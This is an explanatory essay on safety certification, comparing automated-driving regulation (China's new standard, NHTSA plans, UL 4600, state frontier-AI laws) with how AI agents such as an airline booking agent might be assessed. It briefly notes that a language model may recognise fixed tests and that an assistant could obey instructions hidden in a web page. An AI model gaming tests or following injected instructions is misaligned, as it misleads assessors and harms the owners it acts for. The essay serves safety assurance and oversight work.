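In August 2026, China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which applies from 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers self-driving cars that need a person ready to take over, and those that can drive without one in limited conditions. It excludes automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life, test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads, and guard against misuse and abuse. TechNode adds that the standard covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

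China's delegate told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The Chinese standard may therefore require something like a safety case, though neither China Daily nor TechNode mentions safety cases, UL 4600 or ISO 21448.

The American government is planning a different kind of rule, based on binding tests. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to identify the "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs and devise tests for them. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will first ask the public and the industry for comments, and it hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029. Separately,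 on 31 July it opened a year of comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A binding test might check that an agent refuses to cancel a booking when the passenger has already flown part of the journey. The developer could run the test and know whether the agent passes. But a fixed list of tests omits whatever its writers did not think of, and a language model may recognise the tests. A safety case can cover more, but the outcome is less certain because two competent assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

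### Koopman's proposal to make UL 4600 a regulation

That uncertainty is an obstacle to making UL 4600 American law. Federal vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can tell for itself whether it complies. In May 2025, Koopman proposed in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, to adapt UL 4600 into a regulatory standard by making it "objective and repeatable".

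The easier parts of UL 4600 to adapt would be its repeatable requirements, meaning those on which different assessors reach the same verdict from the same material. Assessors should nearly always agree on whether a safety case has a hazard log, whether each claim is linked to some evidence, and whether each safety performance indicator has a threshold. They will agree less often on whether the evidence is good enough. A regulator that enforced only the repeatable requirements could treat manufacturers consistently, but it would also reward manufacturers that fill in every heading without thinking further about safety.

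The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests another legal route, in which the government would require safety cases through a procedural rule, like the existing rules on reporting and record-keeping, and leave vehicle safety standards to cover measurable performance. Officials would review documents and audit companies without having to approve each vehicle before sale. Separating the two kinds of rule is sensible, though carmakers unsurprisingly prefer to avoid prior approval, and it would also suit software agents. A law could require every software agent an airline uses to have a refund limit that inspectors can test, and require the airline to keep a safety case for everything that no simple test covers.

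### What exists for software agents

No comparable approval system exists for software agents in general. The nearest thing to product certification is UL 3115, the basis for the certificates that UL Solutions issued in March 2026. UL Solutions says it can be used to evaluate any AI-based product for robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability, along with the maker's governance. It describes UL 3115 as an "outline of investigation", whereas UL 4600 is a "standard for safety" and the one it presents for building safety cases. A UL 3115 certificate for the airline agent would therefore show that a laboratory had evaluated the product against UL's criteria, but not necessarily that anyone had made a case for its safety in this airline's booking system.

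Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers | What the airline learns about its model's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
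| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | It has a public policy on risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | It has a public policy and faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, and an independent audit every year | Someone outside the company has audited it |

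None of these laws requires a safety case for a particular deployment. They apply to the company that trained the model, so the airline has no duties under them. They also mainly address much larger harms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The airline's agent could issue wrong refunds for years and still fall far below these thresholds.

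The general assistant's developer may well be a frontier developer, so the laws would cover the company directly. But an audit of the company would not show whether the assistant can safely operate its owner's bank account.

Illinois has adopted about half of the UN approach to cars. Its annual audit of a developer resembles the audit of a carmaker's safety management system, but the UN rules also require a safety case for the driving system itself. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, considers it significant that the draft required both. A well-run company can still connect a model to the wrong tool, and an audit of its procedures may not reveal this. To cover such errors, a law would also have to require a safety case, from the deployer in the airline's case and from the developer in the case of the general assistant.

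### Three certificates an assessor could honestly sign

A certificate for an agent can be truthful if it names the exact system, the evidence and the exclusions. The following examples use the invented figures from earlier sections. An assessor of the airline agent might write:

> I examined the safety case for version 12 of the airline's booking agent, which uses a fixed version of its language model. The safety case covers changes, cancellations and refunds for passengers logged in to the website. Ordinary program code limits every action to the passenger's own booking, and every refund to the ticket price. In 300,000 simulated requests, the airline's checkers found no harmful action. They catch about 94 percent of planted errors, so I put the rate of harmful actions below 1 in 94,000, with 95 percent confidence, for requests like those in the test. Nobody has measured how often the agent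 gives false advice about fares. The airline paid for this assessment. The assessment lapses if the model, the tools or the mix of requests changes.

The airline narrowly failed to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000 because its checkers miss some errors. It would need about 320,000 clean runs to show this. The estimate that the checkers catch 94 percent of errors comes from a trial with only 50 planted errors, so a cautious assessor would also ask for a larger trial.

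The coding agent's certificate would cover less:

> The coding agent's password lets it read the live database but not change it. I tried 40 kinds of command that would alter records, and the database rejected them all. The company found no harmful outcomes in 74,000 test tasks that involved deleting files or test data. This supports a rate of harmful outcomes below 1 in 20,000 for such tasks, if the checkers missed nothing. The company has not finished testing other tasks, so I give no rate for them. The agent can run any command inside its private copy of the code. I did not assess whether the programs it writes are correct or secure.

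A customer of the software company might care most about the last sentence, since faulty programs could reach the live system after a programmer accepts them. The assessor cannot address that risk by examining the agent's permissions. The company would need a separate safety case for the software it sells.

For the general assistant, an assessor could certify only limits:

> The assistant cannot change its own permissions. It needs its owner's approval to spend more than $100 a day or write to a new recipient. The bank, the email service and the operating system enforce these limits, and I tested each one. Within these limits, the assistant could still buy the wrong thing, send a private file to someone its owner knows, or obey instructions hidden in a web page. I have no reliable estimate of how often it will do these things. This certificate does not mean that the assistant is safe for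 any particular task.

A developer may hesitate to publish that on its website, but it is useful to an owner who can afford to lose $100 and keeps no sensitive files on the computer. It also warns off owners who do keep sensitive files there.

### Who pays the assessor

Under UL 4600, the assessor may work for the manufacturer, and so has a reason to please it. An outside laboratory is more independent in some ways, but it wants repeat business, and UL's for-profit affiliate also belongs to the panel that votes on the standard's text. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its cars are safe enough for public roads.

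The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that internal reviewers should qualify if they are organisationally separate from the developers, because they know the system and already have access to confidential material. This is a fair argument for internal review, but not for relying on it alone. Employees are well placed to find mistakes in the harness, but it is hard for them to tell the board that the company's definition of "acceptably safe" is self-serving.

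Review by a government authority removes the commercial relationship between assessor and manufacturer, but it can give manufacturers a reason to apply wherever the review is easiest. A British delegate explained to the UN working party that a draft requirement on authorities' competence applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that accept it. Buyers in dozens of countries may therefore depend on one authority's judgement. For agents, a regulator could instead choose the assessor and charge the developer a fixed fee, so that a lenient assessor would not attract more customers.

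### Too few qualified people

The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft requires. It also complains that the draft did not specify reviewers' qualifications or who is responsible if a reviewer approves a system that later proves dangerous. The carmakers would benefit from less review, but a shortage of qualified assessors is plausible because assessing driverless cars requires knowledge of safety engineering, machine learning and statistics, and few people know all three well.

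The shortage would be worse for agents, because there could be far more agents than car models. Suppose 10,000 companies each deploy one agent, a full assessment takes eight person-weeks, and the model changes four times a year. If every change requires a new assessment, assessments would take 320,000 person-weeks a year, or about 7,000 full-time assessors. If three-quarters of the evidence still applies after each change, three of the four assessments take only two person-weeks each. The work would then need about 3,000 assessors, which is still a lot for a profession that hardly exists.

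A certification scheme could reduce the work further by dividing it. One team could assess the model's test results once for all its users, and others could assess standard guards, such as a refund limit that many airlines use. Each airline's assessor would then examine only the connections to that airline's own systems. Full assessments should go first to agents that can cause large or irreversible losses, and an agent that only suggests film titles does not need eight weeks of an expert's time.

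### What stays secret

UL 4600 lets a developer keep its whole safety case private. The Alliance worries about even limited disclosure, because a safety case reveals design choices, testing methods and relationships with suppliers. It also points out that opponents in a US lawsuit could demand the documents. A company that expects its hazard log to appear in court may write less in it, making it less useful to its engineers.

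The carmakers ask for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and protection against having their internal safety analyses used as admissions in court. Redacted versions seem reasonable for agents because publishing a working prompt injection would help attackers. But a developer can publish the top claim, the permitted uses, the measured failure rate and the exclusions without revealing how the agent works. The three sample certificates contain little else. Protecting hazard logs in court is harder to justify, because people who suffer losses may need them to prove the company knew of the danger.

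Incident data raise the same conflict. Consumer Reports wants carmakers to report whether a car had left its operational design domain, whether it tried to reach a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff were involved, together with the distance driven. The equivalent for the airline agent would be the number of requests, harmful outcomes and transfers to employees. Those totals would let outsiders check the failure rate on the certificate without revealing passengers' bookings or the agent's code.

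### False reassurance

People may read "certified" as "safe", whatever the certificate covers. Once the Illinois audits begin, an airline could advertise that its agent runs on "an independently audited model". That might be true, but passengers would probably take it to mean that someone had checked how the agent handles refunds.

A certificate that gives only an average crash rate can be accurate and favourable yet omit specific safety problems. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but Claims Journal reports that the company recalled thousands of them and suspended motorway driving after cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

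A company should be allowed to use the word "certified" only beside the permitted uses, the main exclusions and the certificate's expiry date. For the airline agent, the notice could fit above the chat window: "Certified for changing, cancelling and refunding your booking. Not certified for advice about fares," followed by the expiry date. This rule would work better than banning certificates, because under a ban companies would still make safety claims in their own words, with less evidence.
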